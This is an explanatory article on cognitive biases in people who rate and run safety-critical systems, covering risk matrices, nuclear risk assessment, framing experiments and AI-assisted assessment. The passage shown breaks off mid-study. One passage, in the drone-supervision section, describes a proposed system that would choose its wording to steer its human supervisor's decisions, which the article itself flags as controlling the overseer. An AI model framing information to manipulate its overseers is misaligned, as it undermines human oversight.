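# Cognitive biases in people who run and assess safety-critical systems, and what they mean for AI-assisted risk assessment

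## What a risk assessment is and who makes it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage, such as a reactor, an aircraft or a chemical plant. Many are part of critical infrastructure, which is the power, water, transport and communications that a society depends on. Serious accidents in these systems are rare, so anyone estimating how likely the next one is has few past cases to count and must rely partly on judgement. Human judgement under uncertainty goes wrong in partly predictable ways, which psychologists call cognitive biases, and expertise does not eliminate them. People now sometimes use AI systems to help them judge risk, and sometimes have to judge the risk of the AI systems themselves.

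A risk assessment answers three questions listed in the *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): what can go wrong, how often, and what happens if it does. The answers can be a rating on a five-point scale or a computed frequency with an uncertainty range, and people supply the inputs for both.

### Operator, assessor, overseer

An operator runs the system in real time. When an alarm sounds in a control room, the operator may have only minutes to decide what it means and what to do.

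A risk assessor works for a company or a regulator and rates how likely and how severe a hazard is. This work takes days, often longer, and usually happens away from the plant. The assessor has more time than the operator but much poorer feedback. An operator who misreads a valve position may well find out before the shift ends, but an assessor who estimates that an event happens once in a million years, when the true rate is once in ten thousand, will almost certainly never learn of the mistake.

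An overseer monitors an AI system and has the power to reject, correct or stop it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes three forms of the job. A supervisor watches a system that acts on its own and steps in when it misreads the situation. A gatekeeper must approve each high-impact action before the system can carry it out. A policy-maker sets the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must refer a matter to a human. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make such oversight possible in high-risk systems.

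One person can hold two of these jobs at once. A grid operator who must approve an AI system's plan for restoring power after a blackout is also the system's overseer, and has to judge both the state of the grid and the quality of the plan in the same few minutes.

### One rating on the aviation matrix

The most common tool for rating a risk in aviation is the risk matrix. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, explains it in *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023). The assessor picks a probability from 1 (extremely improbable) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible). Together they form an index, such as 3B, which falls into one of three zones. The table below follows ICAO's standard example. *Framing Effect in Safety Risk Probability Assessment* (Uyar and Paksoy, 2020) reproduces the same example, but with "unacceptable"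 in place of ICAO's "intolerable".

| Probability | A Catastrophic | B Hazardous | C Major | D Minor | E Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4 Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3 Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2 Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
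| 1 Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

ICAO works through a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. An airline parked its aircraft without knowing for how long, so it did not follow the manufacturer's instructions for long-term storage. The aircraft stood for more than six months. Many of the staff who track their maintenance were on furlough, some critical tasks were not done on time, and some parts passed their life limits. The airline now wants to fly the aircraft again. ICAO rates the severity B (hazardous), which covers serious injury, major equipment damage or a large loss of safety margin, and the probability 4. The resulting index, 4B, is intolerable, so the airline must reduce the risk at once or stop the activity.

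Suppose a second assessor reads the same file and chooses 3, one row away from the first assessor's choice. The index becomes 3B, which is tolerable, and management may accept the risk with mitigation. ICAO defines an event at level 4 as one that "has occurred infrequently" and an event at level 3 as one that "has occurred rarely", and two careful people might not agree on which applies.

Assessors could also disagree about what the probability rating in this case refers to. ICAO defines safety risk probability as the likelihood of the consequence, here a serious injury, which is much less likely than a malfunction. But its text calls the probability of a malfunction on the first flight very high, which might suggest a 5. An assessor thinking of malfunctions and one thinking of injuries could therefore choose ratings two rows apart, even if they agreed on the facts. ICAO offers the case only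 as a demonstration and notes that no data support the index.

Most one-row disagreements about probability would leave the risk in the same zone. The matrix allows twenty single steps up in probability (four in each of five columns), and seven of them change the zone. Three of those seven turn a tolerable risk into an intolerable one (2A to 3A, 3B to 4B and 4C to 5C), and these are in the columns where severity is high.

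ICAO openly acknowledges the matrix's weaknesses. Different users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk, and very different risks can share a zone. For example, 5E, a frequent nuisance, is as tolerable as 3B. Inspectors also find users who start from the zone they want and adjust the definitions or data until the rating falls in it. Better wording will not fix this last problem, because it comes from the users' motives. The matrix is still widely used. It is one of the eight methods in ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026), where SRM stands for safety risk management. The overview concludes that no single method suits every need or every type of system.

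### Computing a frequency instead

Nuclear regulators ask for a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which is more detailed than a risk matrix. Analysts compute accident probabilities from the failure rates of parts and people. They begin with an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core, and estimate how often it happens. An event tree then sets out the ways the plant might respond, with a branch wherever a safeguard works or fails. Fault trees break each safeguard down into pumps, valves and power supplies to find the combinations of failures that would disable it. Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate the chance that the crew makes an error that affects the outcome. They multiply the frequency of each initiating event by the probability that it leads to core damage, then add the results to get the core damage frequency, stated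 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling equipment fails once in 1,000 demands, and the crew omits a necessary manual step once in 100 times. If either failure leads to core damage, this pipe adds about 0.001 × (0.001 + 0.01), or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, to the core damage frequency. If another analyst estimates that the crew omits the step once in 1,000 times, the pipe's contribution falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the same plant.

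A shift of that size can matter to a regulator. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares national criteria and finds that 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year is a common benchmark for core damage, with 10⁻⁴ widespread for existing plants. The US regulator's objective is 10⁻⁴, the Dutch limit is 10⁻⁶, and regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no figure. Some countries treat their number as a legal limit and others as a guide for decisions, so the consequences of the same error in an estimate differ from country to country.

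The NRC warns against reading a PRA as one number, since the result is a distribution of values for each outcome. The uncertainty is smallest for estimates of core damage, larger for estimates of how much radioactive material escapes, and largest for estimates of health effects, because these depend on things like the wind.

Part of the uncertainty comes from inputs that nobody can measure well. Large pipes in reactors hardly ever break, so no one can simply count the breaks. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, lists areas in which expert judgement has stood in for sparse data:

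- the frequency of pipe breaks and other losses of coolant
- the probability of human error
- earthquake hazard at nuclear sites
- the chance of a volcanic event at a proposed waste repository

Expert elicitation is a formal way of gathering expert judgement, with a panel, a shared set of data and peer review. Regulators also use expert judgement in their everyday work. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* reports that NRC programmes that rate events at running plants use experts' estimates of equipment failure and human error where operating data are too sparse, and that they sought those estimates informally in the past.

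The NRC sets limits on the use of elicitation, which gathers and weighs existing knowledge but does not necessarily create any. For the most critical systems, such as those that shut down a reactor, a reviewer should ask the plant's owner for missing evidence rather than substitute an opinion. But for a pipe that has never broken, there may be no further evidence to ask for.

### Bias, noise and framing

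A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgement to depart from a stated standard in a predictable direction. For example, a team of engineers has a bias if it repeatedly estimates the pump failure rate at half the rate recorded in the maintenance log.

The "stated standard" in this definition depends on what is being estimated. For a pump, it can be the log. There is no log for a core damage frequency, and the NRC accepts that the true answer is unknown. Under its guidance, a judgement is therefore biased when it misses the centre of the range of views in the technical community. This is a workable test of whether a panel represents its field, but it cannot detect an error that the whole field shares.

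Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. For example, two inspectors might read the same file on a leaking valve, and one rates the leak minor while the other rates it serious. *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026) starts from the expectation that experts with the same training, qualifications and information should reach similar decisions, and examines how far nuclear regulatory staff do. Some variation is legitimate because plants differ, so a difference counts as noise only if the case is the same.

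A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. For example, an assessor might call it very unlikely that a technician will miss an oil leak, but only fairly likely that the technician will find it.

Noise and bias need different remedies. Averaging many independent judgements reduces noise but not a shared bias. If a form asks every assessor the same slanted question, their answers may agree closely and all be biased in the same direction, and their agreement would not reveal the problem.

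### Description invariance

A framing effect violates description invariance, the standard that equivalent descriptions of a case should get equal judgements. Two statements are complementary if exactly one of them must be true, such as "the leak is found" and "the leak is missed". For these, the standard requires that if the first has probability P, the second has probability 1 − P. Uyar and Paksoy give the example of an engine part that has a 0.002 probability of failing and therefore a 0.998 probability of not failing.

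This allows a researcher to test for framing without knowing the true risk. For example, the researcher could randomly split a large number of assessors into two groups, asking one for the probability that a technician misses the leak and the other for the probability that the technician finds it. Suppose the first group's average answer is 0.2 and the second's is 0.6, which implies 0.4 for missing the leak. At least one average must be wrong, whatever the true rate of missed leaks, and because the groups were split at random, the wording is the likely cause of the difference. Uyar and Paksoy applied the same logic to safety staff in Turkish business aviation and found a significant shift for two of five risks.

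Two small groups can differ through noise alone, so the comparison needs enough people or repeated answers from the same people. Passing the test also proves little about accuracy. Assessors who say 0.3 for missing and 0.7 for finding are consistent, but they may still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Researchers can't subtract a rating from 1 to find how likely an event is not to happen, as they could with a probability, so they flip the scale. A 5 becomes 1, a 4 becomes 2 and a 3 stays the same. This is reasonable on the scale that Uyar and Paksoy used, which ran from "very low" to "very high" with no labels in between. It doesn't work with ICAO's labels. Level 3, "remote", means unlikely but possible, so the event's absence must be likely, but flipping the scale would rate that 3 as well. A fair test of wording on the official matrix would need actual probabilities, or labels that mirror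 each other.

### Where AI enters

In an AI-assisted risk assessment, an AI system proposes hazards, estimates, ratings or actions, and a person decides. AI can be used at several points in the assessment. Sharma and Pursiainen describe current uses relevant to most of these points, but they do so by sector and type of task rather than for individual plants.

- Proposing hazards comes first, since nobody rates a hazard that is missing from the list. Sharma and Pursiainen find that the literature stresses AI's value before a crisis, in anticipation and risk management, and they expect less of it in truly novel situations for which no historical data exist.
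- Estimating probabilities is closest to practice in predictive maintenance, where a system works from sensor data to judge when a part will need attention. Drones and robots now support this work on transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms.
- Ranking alarms builds on the detection of anomalies and faults, which is already in use across energy and transport. The gain is not automatic, because a continuous stream of machine alerts can itself overload an operator.
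- Recommending actions covers decisions such as how to restore service after an outage. Sharma and Pursiainen would have a human approve these before anything happens. They make an exception for tasks like balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, where a person is physically too slow to take part.

Last, AI can enter a risk assessment as the system being assessed. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assessor then has to ask the usual three questions about the software itself. Sharma and Pursiainen write that it can go wrong in two ways, by failing to act when it should or by acting when it should not.

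For a pump, the assessor can look up how often similar pumps have failed. A new AI component may have no comparable history, and its behaviour may become unpredictable in conditions its training data did not cover. The assessor then has to rely on judgement, possibly with advice from a second AI system.

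## How wording changes the risk judgements of safety professionals

Much of the research on framing derives from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that an unusual disease would kill 600 Americans unless someone acted, and offered two programmes. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who read this version, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose D, according to the summary in Uyar and Paksoy.

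A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble. A and B use gain wording, which describes an outcome by what is saved or succeeds, while C and D use loss wording, which describes it by what is lost or fails. Switching from gain to loss wording cut the share of people choosing the sure option from 72% to 22%.

Later experiments find a smaller effect. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an analysis of more than 40 studies built like the disease problem. In these studies, 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original experiment. The effect is still reliable. It appeared in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, and when researchers varied the number of lives, the probabilities and the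 subject (money, animals or crops instead of people).

### Prospect theory

The leading explanation is prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It differs from ordinary expected value in two ways. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, rather than by the situation it leaves them in, and they weigh it by a distorted version of its probability.

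The value function converts an outcome x into a subjective value v(x). With the typical parameters from 1992, it is:

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. (Kühberger cites a later analysis of over 600 estimates that puts the average nearer 2.)

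The weighting function converts a probability p into a decision weight w(p):

- w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

Prospect theory's probability weighting function gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a two-thirds chance of a loss gets about 56%.

Suppose a fault puts 600 MW of electricity demand at risk. A grid operator can disconnect part of the network, which keeps 200 MW supplied for certain, or try a switching sequence that has a one-in-three chance of keeping all 600 MW and otherwise keeps nothing. On average, both options keep 200 MW. The table gives the subjective value of each option, first with the outcomes described as megawatts kept and then as megawatts lost.

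| Wording | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Gamble as a share of the sure option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | 200 MW kept: 105.9 | 600 MW kept: 0.3360 × 278.5 = 93.6 | 0.88 |
| Loss | 400 MW lost: −438.5 | 600 MW lost: 0.5636 × −626.5 = −353.1 | 0.81 |

When the options are worded as gains, the gamble is worth 0.88 times as much as the sure gain, so we would expect the operator to take the sure option. When they are worded as losses, the gamble weighs 0.81 times as much as the sure loss, so we would expect the operator to gamble. The preference reverses even though nothing about the grid has changed.

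The curve of the value function is enough to cause this reversal. If the operator took the probabilities at face value, the ratios would be 0.88 and 0.95, and the preference would still reverse. The weighting function mainly makes the gamble more attractive under loss wording. People often attribute the reversal to loss aversion, but it plays no part because both options are losses under loss wording, so the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both and cancels.

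The revised theory is less accurate for small probabilities, which matter most for serious accidents. It assumes that people give these probabilities too much weight, so it predicts that they will gamble for an unlikely gain and accept a small certain loss to avoid an unlikely larger one. With the parameters above, people should value a 1% chance of keeping 600 MW about three times as much as keeping 6 MW for certain. But when Kühberger and two colleagues reviewed the published framing experiments in 1999, they did not find that the usual pattern reversed at low probabilities.

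### Other explanations

Kühberger describes a result that prospect theory cannot easily explain. The disease problem gives both outcomes of the gamble (600 saved or nobody saved) but only one outcome of the sure option (200 saved). The framing effect disappears if the experimenter either adds to the sure option that 400 people will not be saved or deletes the statement that the gamble may save nobody. In prospect theory an outcome of zero has zero value, so mentioning it should make no difference.

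Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, can explain the deletion result. According to the theory, people reduce numbers to their simplest meaning. The sure option becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will". Saving some is better than perhaps saving none, so people take the sure option. When the options are described in terms of deaths, the choice is between "some die" and "some die or no one dies", and the gamble looks better. When the words about saving nobody are deleted, both options reduce to "some people will be saved", so people have no reason to prefer either.

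A different explanation is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The sure option is then better than the gamble under gain wording, because more than 200 might survive. Under loss wording, "400 people will die" becomes "at least 400", which makes the sure option worse than the gamble. People who read the sentences this way can consistently choose differently under the two wordings. The psychologist David Mandel found in 2014 that framing effects vanished when he wrote "exactly 200". But in 2016, Reyna and two colleagues taught people in detail that 200 saved meant 400 dead, checked with quizzes that they had understood, and still found strong framing effects. The "at least" reading probably accounts for some of the effect but not all of it.

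Kühberger thinks that framing effects show people communicating sensibly rather than reasoning badly. Speakers tend to describe a glass as half full when they had expected it to be emptier, so the phrase hints at what they expected. If a colleague tells the grid operator, "We would keep 200 MW," the operator might reasonably infer that the colleague had feared worse and thinks the option is a good one.

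This defence holds only if someone chose the words with the case in mind. Wording from a template written years ago contains no hint about this particular fault, so it gives an operator no reason to judge the risk differently. Language also cannot fully explain framing effects. Kühberger cites an experiment in which researchers trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then gave them all the same choice between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Although only their expectations differed, the birds showed a framing effect like that of humans.

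He concludes that framing effects have no single cause. It also seems hard to identify people who are immune to them, since researchers have found few consistent links between susceptibility to framing and thinking style, personality or skill with numbers.

### Choices by people in safety-related jobs

Most people in these experiments had no particular experience of managing risk. Hill, Kusev and van Schaik (2019), in *Choice Under Risk*, gave problems modelled on the disease problem to 60 people in jobs where a mistake can injure someone, such as police officers, medical workers, maintenance workers and bus or train drivers. They also gave them to 60 white-collar workers, such as investment bankers and sales executives. Each person made 32 choices about health, ecology, technology and finance.

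Loss wording roughly doubled the odds that people in safety-related jobs would choose the gamble (odds ratio 2.08), which is the usual pattern in framing research. In the white-collar group, it roughly halved them (0.51). The study's follow-up text mistakenly reverses both directions, but its odds ratios agree with its abstract. Hill and colleagues suggest that people learn a habit of caution or risk-taking at work, or choose jobs that suit the habit they already have. Each group had only 60 people, all recruited by a marketing company, so the white-collar result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. But there is no sign in the study that safety-related work protects people from framing.

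Regulators have similar preferences. In *Implications of behavioural economics for public regulation*, Szkudlarek (2025) tested 157 officials at Poland's energy regulator, 107 at its telecoms regulator and 102 people who worked for neither. One question offered a choice between a decision that would certainly benefit consumers and one with an even chance of twice the benefit or none. A matching question offered a choice between a certain loss and an even chance of twice the loss or none.

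| Group | Chose the certain benefit | Gambled to avoid the loss | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy regulator | 84.7% | 75.2% | 63.7% |
| Telecoms regulator | 78.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Non-officials | 69.6% | 79.4% | 54.9% |

Prospect theory predicts this pattern, which psychologists call the reflection effect. It differs from a framing effect, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same outcome, as in the disease problem. In Szkudlarek's questions, consumers gain in one case and lose in the other, so an official can answer them differently without contradiction. The results suggest that officials have the preferences that would make them vulnerable to rewording, but the study did not test whether rewording changes their answers.

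Another of his experiments comes closer to testing the effect of presentation. Officials chose between two regulatory decisions on two occasions, and each time the question also listed decisions they could not select. About 78% of the energy officials changed their choice between occasions. Some people would change their minds anyway, and the experiment had no comparison condition without the extra options, so it is unclear how much of the switching those options caused.

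"Framing" sometimes refers more broadly to the story around a decision. Müller and Blunk (2024), in *Adapt/Exchange decisions or generic choices*, tested whether an industrial story makes people more protective of a plant. They recruited 66 people from a university's pool of volunteers. Some learned about a chemical plant built from replaceable modules, where they could solve a problem by adjusting a module's settings or exchanging the module. Adjusting was more likely to spoil the product, and exchanging was more likely to damage the plant. Others saw the same percentages attached to "option 1" and "option 2".

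People who knew about the plant and heard that both kinds of damage were equally serious exchanged the module in 75.2% of trials. People with the generic options made the equivalent choice in 75.8%, so the setting hardly changed what people chose. Müller and Blunk had expected those who knew about the plant to favour its safety. When a third group heard that plant damage was much worse, the figure dropped to 31.2%. People should respond to such a statement, because severity is a fact about the case rather than a way of describing it.

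In interviews afterwards, many participants said they had ignored the decimal point and treated a 0.6% risk to the plant like a 6% risk to the product. They had made 360 quick choices and were not plant operators, so it is uncertain whether professionals would do the same. Risk assessors often compare numbers that differ by far more than a factor of ten.

### Rating a single event

Participants in all these experiments chose between options with stated probabilities, whereas an assessor filling in a risk matrix has to estimate the probability and has no options to choose between.

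Uyar and Paksoy set this task in their study of Turkish business aviation. They chose business-jet operators because these companies fly small fleets for few hours and collect too little data to calculate how often things go wrong. In a preliminary study with 39 responses, 22 people rated the probability that a pilot or technician cannot find an oil leak during the preflight check, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their average was 1.55. The other 17 rated the probability that the pilot or technician can find it. Their average was 3.88, which is 2.12 when the scale is reversed. The difference between 1.55 and 2.12 was statistically significant.

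Seven months later they ran a larger study with 49 responses, 24 under loss wording and 25 under gain wording. They added 30 people to the original mailing list, so some respondents may have taken part in both studies. The questions now covered five events, and the leak question contrasted "missing" with "finding". The table shows the average risk of the bad outcome under each wording, with the gain-wording answers flipped.

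| Bad outcome | Loss wording | Gain wording | Shift | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing an oil leak before flight | 1.58 | 2.56 | +0.98 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Critical engine failure during take-off | 1.63 | 1.96 | +0.33 | No |
| Injury in severe turbulence | 2.50 | 2.88 | +0.38 | No |
| Meeting birds on final approach | 2.17 | 2.40 | +0.23 | No |
| Missing a checklist item when fatigued | 3.00 | 3.68 | +0.68 | Yes (p < 0.05) |

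Gain wording raised the implied risk of all five events. For the oil leak, the shift was almost a full point, or one row of a five-row matrix. In the aviation matrix, moving a risk by one row can change whether a company may accept it.

Of the two significant results, the one for the leak is stronger than the one for the checklist. Running five tests gives a fair chance of at least one significant result by luck, and Uyar and Paksoy report no correction for this. Repeating their rank test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for the leak and about 0.04 for the checklist. The usual correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, which only the leak result meets.

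They point out that both events with a significant framing effect involve human error, and suggest that people are less certain about human error than about machinery and therefore more open to framing. The evidence for this is thin. The published average for the engine question is 1.96, but the published counts give 2.16. With that correction, the shift for engine failure is 0.53, not far below the 0.68 for the checklist. With about 25 people in each group, one of these shifts could easily be statistically significant and the other not.

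### Do assessors look for reasons to disagree?

Uyar and Paksoy propose that an assessor tries to disprove the statement on the form. If the statement is that a technician will miss the leak, the assessor thinks of everything that helps the technician find it, such as training and procedures, and rates a miss as unlikely. If the statement is that the technician will find the leak, the assessor thinks of poor light, time pressure and tiredness, and becomes less confident that the technician will find it.

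Their evidence comes from the pilot, in which respondents explained their ratings in a sentence or two. In the "cannot find" group, 17 of 22 gave reasons for confidence in the check. In the "can find" group, only 7 of 16 did, after the researchers excluded one unclear answer. This fits the proposal, but people wrote their reasons after choosing a number and may have been justifying it. The researchers also considered the direction of the rating when classifying a reason as positive or negative, so the reasons are not evidence independent of the ratings. They describe the proposal as speculation themselves, and they asked for reasons about only one event.

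A simpler possibility is that gain wording makes people less sure how to answer, so more of them choose the middle of the scale. That would fit the oil leak results, where nine of the 25 people under gain wording chose 3, compared with two of the 24 under loss wording. More answers of 3 would raise the implied risk from 1.58 even if nobody thought a miss was more likely. But this would not explain the checklist results. The checklist average was already 3.00 under loss wording, so more answers in the middle would have left it there. Under gain wording it rose to 3.68.

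Another problem with the checklist question is that its two wordings are not complementary. The loss wording was "missing a checklist item" and the gain wording was "completing a checklist precisely". A tired pilot could go through every item but do one carelessly, which would be neither, so a low rating for precise completion might be correct. The pilot study's wording has a similar weakness, because a technician who *can* find a leak may still fail to. "Missing" and "finding" a leak are true complements, and that question also produced the largest shift.

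People might also prefer low numbers. An assessor who shades every answer down by half a point would underrate whichever outcome the question asked about, missing the leak or finding it. Once the gain-worded ratings are reversed for comparison, the leak would look more dangerous under that wording. This habit would shift the ratings for all five events in the same direction, and researchers could not distinguish it from a search for reasons to disagree using the ratings alone. They could separate the two by asking assessors for reasons before the rating and having someone who has not seen the rating classify those reasons.

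Uyar and Paksoy see their results as support for prospect theory, because gain wording made assessors more cautious. But prospect theory describes how people value outcomes whose probabilities they already know. It makes no obvious prediction about someone who is estimating a probability, not choosing between options. The caution they found resembles the caution in the disease problem, but probably has a different cause.

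### How safe, or how dangerous?

A much larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion as the oil-leak example. *Should I Judge Safety or Danger?* (Stephensen, Schulze and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies with 1,599 people at public avalanche-safety seminars in Norway. The participants were recreational skiers rather than professionals, though many had years of experience in avalanche terrain. They saw photographs of slopes with icons showing steepness, type of avalanche problem and official danger level. On a seven-point scale, half rated how safe each slope was and half rated how dangerous it was. They also said whether they would ski each slope.

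The researchers first predicted that people asked "How safe is it?" would give higher safety ratings than people asked about danger, because a pleasant word would produce a pleasant judgement. The first two studies showed the opposite, and the researchers changed their prediction for the next two. In each of these four studies, the odds of a higher safety rating were between 1.6 and 2 times as great when people rated danger. The effect is smaller than those odds may suggest. In the largest study, with 735 people, the published percentages give an average safety rating of about 3.1 for the "safe" question and 3.4 for the "dangerous" question.

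Stephensen and colleagues attribute the effect of wording to attention. In their account, skiers who are asked how safe a slope is look for evidence of safety, do not find enough, and lower their safety rating. If they are asked how dangerous it is, they look for evidence of danger instead, and lower their danger rating when they do not find enough. Uyar and Paksoy propose a similar explanation that involves an urge to disagree, but Stephensen and colleagues' explanation requires only a habit of checking whether the word in the question applies.

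If missing evidence caused the effect, it should shrink when the evidence is clear. The last two studies therefore included slopes that experts had classed as definitely safe or definitely dangerous. The effect was largest on the dangerous slopes. In the final study, which had only 71 participants, 93% of the ratings from people asked about safety were at the lowest possible level of safety, while 56% of the ratings from people asked about danger were at the highest possible level of danger.

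The labels on the scales may explain this better than attention does. The least safe rating was "not at all safe" on one scale and "completely dangerous" on the other. A slope where an avalanche is likely is not at all safe, but a skier might hesitate to call it completely dangerous, since some people would get down it alive. At the other end, "completely safe" is a stronger claim than "not at all dangerous". Both differences would lead people to rate slopes as less safe when asked about safety rather than danger, even if everyone saw the slopes identically.

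People's stated intentions support this doubt. In the largest study, 42% of answers to "would you ski it" were "yes" after people rated safety and 45% after they rated danger, which was not a significant difference. Judged safety strongly predicted the decision to ski, so Stephensen and colleagues argue that wording affects behaviour indirectly. But wording had little overall effect on intentions, and at the same level of judged safety, people asked about safety were, if anything, more willing to ski than people asked about danger. Part of the framing effect probably came from how people used the rating scale rather than from how much danger they saw.

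A company that uses a risk matrix may skip a repair because different wording led an assessor to give a lower risk rating, even though the assessor is just as worried as before. For a skier, it may not matter much if wording changes only the rating.

### When the direction changes

Gain wording made people more pessimistic about the oil leak and the ski slopes, but in an experiment with drones it made them readier to act, on average. In *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory* (de Souza, Chanel and colleagues, 2020), 20 graduate students supervised three drones that were either delivering first-aid kits to earthquake victims or collecting rocks on Mars. When a drone found something, the student had ten seconds to decide whether it should use one of its eight kits or containers. A message described the same odds as either a gain or a loss, such as a 60% chance that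 the kit would be useful or a 40% chance that it would be wasted. Not answering counted as a no, and students never learned how a mission turned out.

Across 1,982 decisions, gain wording had a modest effect, raising the odds of a "yes" by about 29%. Each kit or container already used raised the odds by about 36%, as students became less protective of their supplies.

Loss wording made students respond less to the odds in the earthquake missions, which the average doesn't show. According to the curves that de Souza and colleagues fitted, students would send a kit with a 60% chance of being useful about 98% of the time under gain wording and 88% under loss wording. With a 20% chance, they would send it about 7% of the time under gain wording and 17% under loss wording.

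Some of what looks like a framing effect may be misreading under time pressure. Some students reported that they did not notice at first that there were two kinds of message, and looked only at the number. A student who sees "80%" and misses the word "wasted" will send a kit that is probably useless. The researchers hope to build a system that chooses the wording most likely to bring the operator's decision into line with the mission's guidelines. Such a system would use framing to control the person who is supposed to be supervising.

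The form of the answer can reverse the effect of wording, even when people judge a single event. Stephensen and colleagues describe two experiments on life expectancy. People who estimated the probability of living to a certain age gave answers that implied longer lives than people who estimated the probability of dying by that age. When people instead completed the sentence "I expect to live to" or "I expect to die by" with an age, those who saw "die by" gave older ages.

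So the disease problem is a poor guide to how wording affects ratings on a hazard form, because it concerns choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, where gain wording favours the sure outcome. Ratings of a single event can move towards caution or away from it, depending on the words, the scale labels and the kind of answer requested. Uyar and Paksoy suggest having assessors rate each risk under both wordings and keep the higher rating. A company that instead wanted to correct old ratings by adding a fixed amount to those made under loss wording would first have to measure the shift on its own form, because in the Turkish data it ranged from about a quarter of a point to a full point.

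## Biases in the control room during an event

When an alarm sounds, the crew has to work out from its instruments what is wrong, often within minutes, while the plant keeps changing. The danger lies more in what the crew believes first and what it looks for next than in how someone words a question on a rating form.

### From alarm to action

Experienced operators often diagnose by recognition. As the psychologist Herbert Simon described it, a cue calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. The crew then finds the written procedure whose entry conditions match what it sees and follows its steps. Nuclear emergency procedures deal with symptoms, such as falling pressure, so a crew can use them without knowing the cause. The procedures work well if their writers foresaw the event, but many serious events combine several faults.

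Suppose the level in a tank appears to fall and the crew blames a faulty gauge. If the operators look up the gauge's repair history but send nobody to check the floor for water, they show confirmation bias, which means seeking or weighting evidence to support what one already believes. If a second gauge falls and they call that one faulty too, they show fixation on their first diagnosis. If they keep pumping because they have already started, even though the reason for pumping has gone, they show plan continuation. If the one operator with doubts keeps quiet because everyone else seems sure, the crew may be showing groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis applied this term to close-knit groups whose wish to agree overrides a realistic look at the alternatives.

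### Five crews and a hidden leak

*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) looked for such behaviour in recordings of five licensed crews. The crews had worked through two emergencies in a simulator at Halden, Norway, in 2014 for a different study. Procedures alone were not enough to handle either emergency well.

The researchers looked for misapplied expertise and confirmation bias. Operators misapply expertise when they treat an unfamiliar plant as if it were their own. The simulator copied a Swedish reactor, and the crews came from plants in another country. The researchers expected crews who misapplied their expertise to double-check too little. They expected crews with confirmation bias to keep their early diagnoses and search only where their favoured diagnosis led them to expect trouble.

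A former operator and trainer had already annotated the recordings and scored each crew from 1 to 5 on the main tasks. Andersen, the first author, read a report on each crew's performance and marked the good and bad behaviour the trainer had noted. He replayed those moments, sorted them into categories, and then compared the high-scoring crews with the low-scoring ones.

In the first scenario, a blast near the plant preceded leaks in two of its three steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. A small leak began in generator 2 after 12 minutes and a larger one in generator 3 after 20. The crew needed to isolate both generators because their relief valves could release radioactive material into the air. But the leak in generator 3 grew until it hid the one in generator 2. Operators could attribute the radiation reading at generator 2 to "shine", radiation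 from a large leak nearby.

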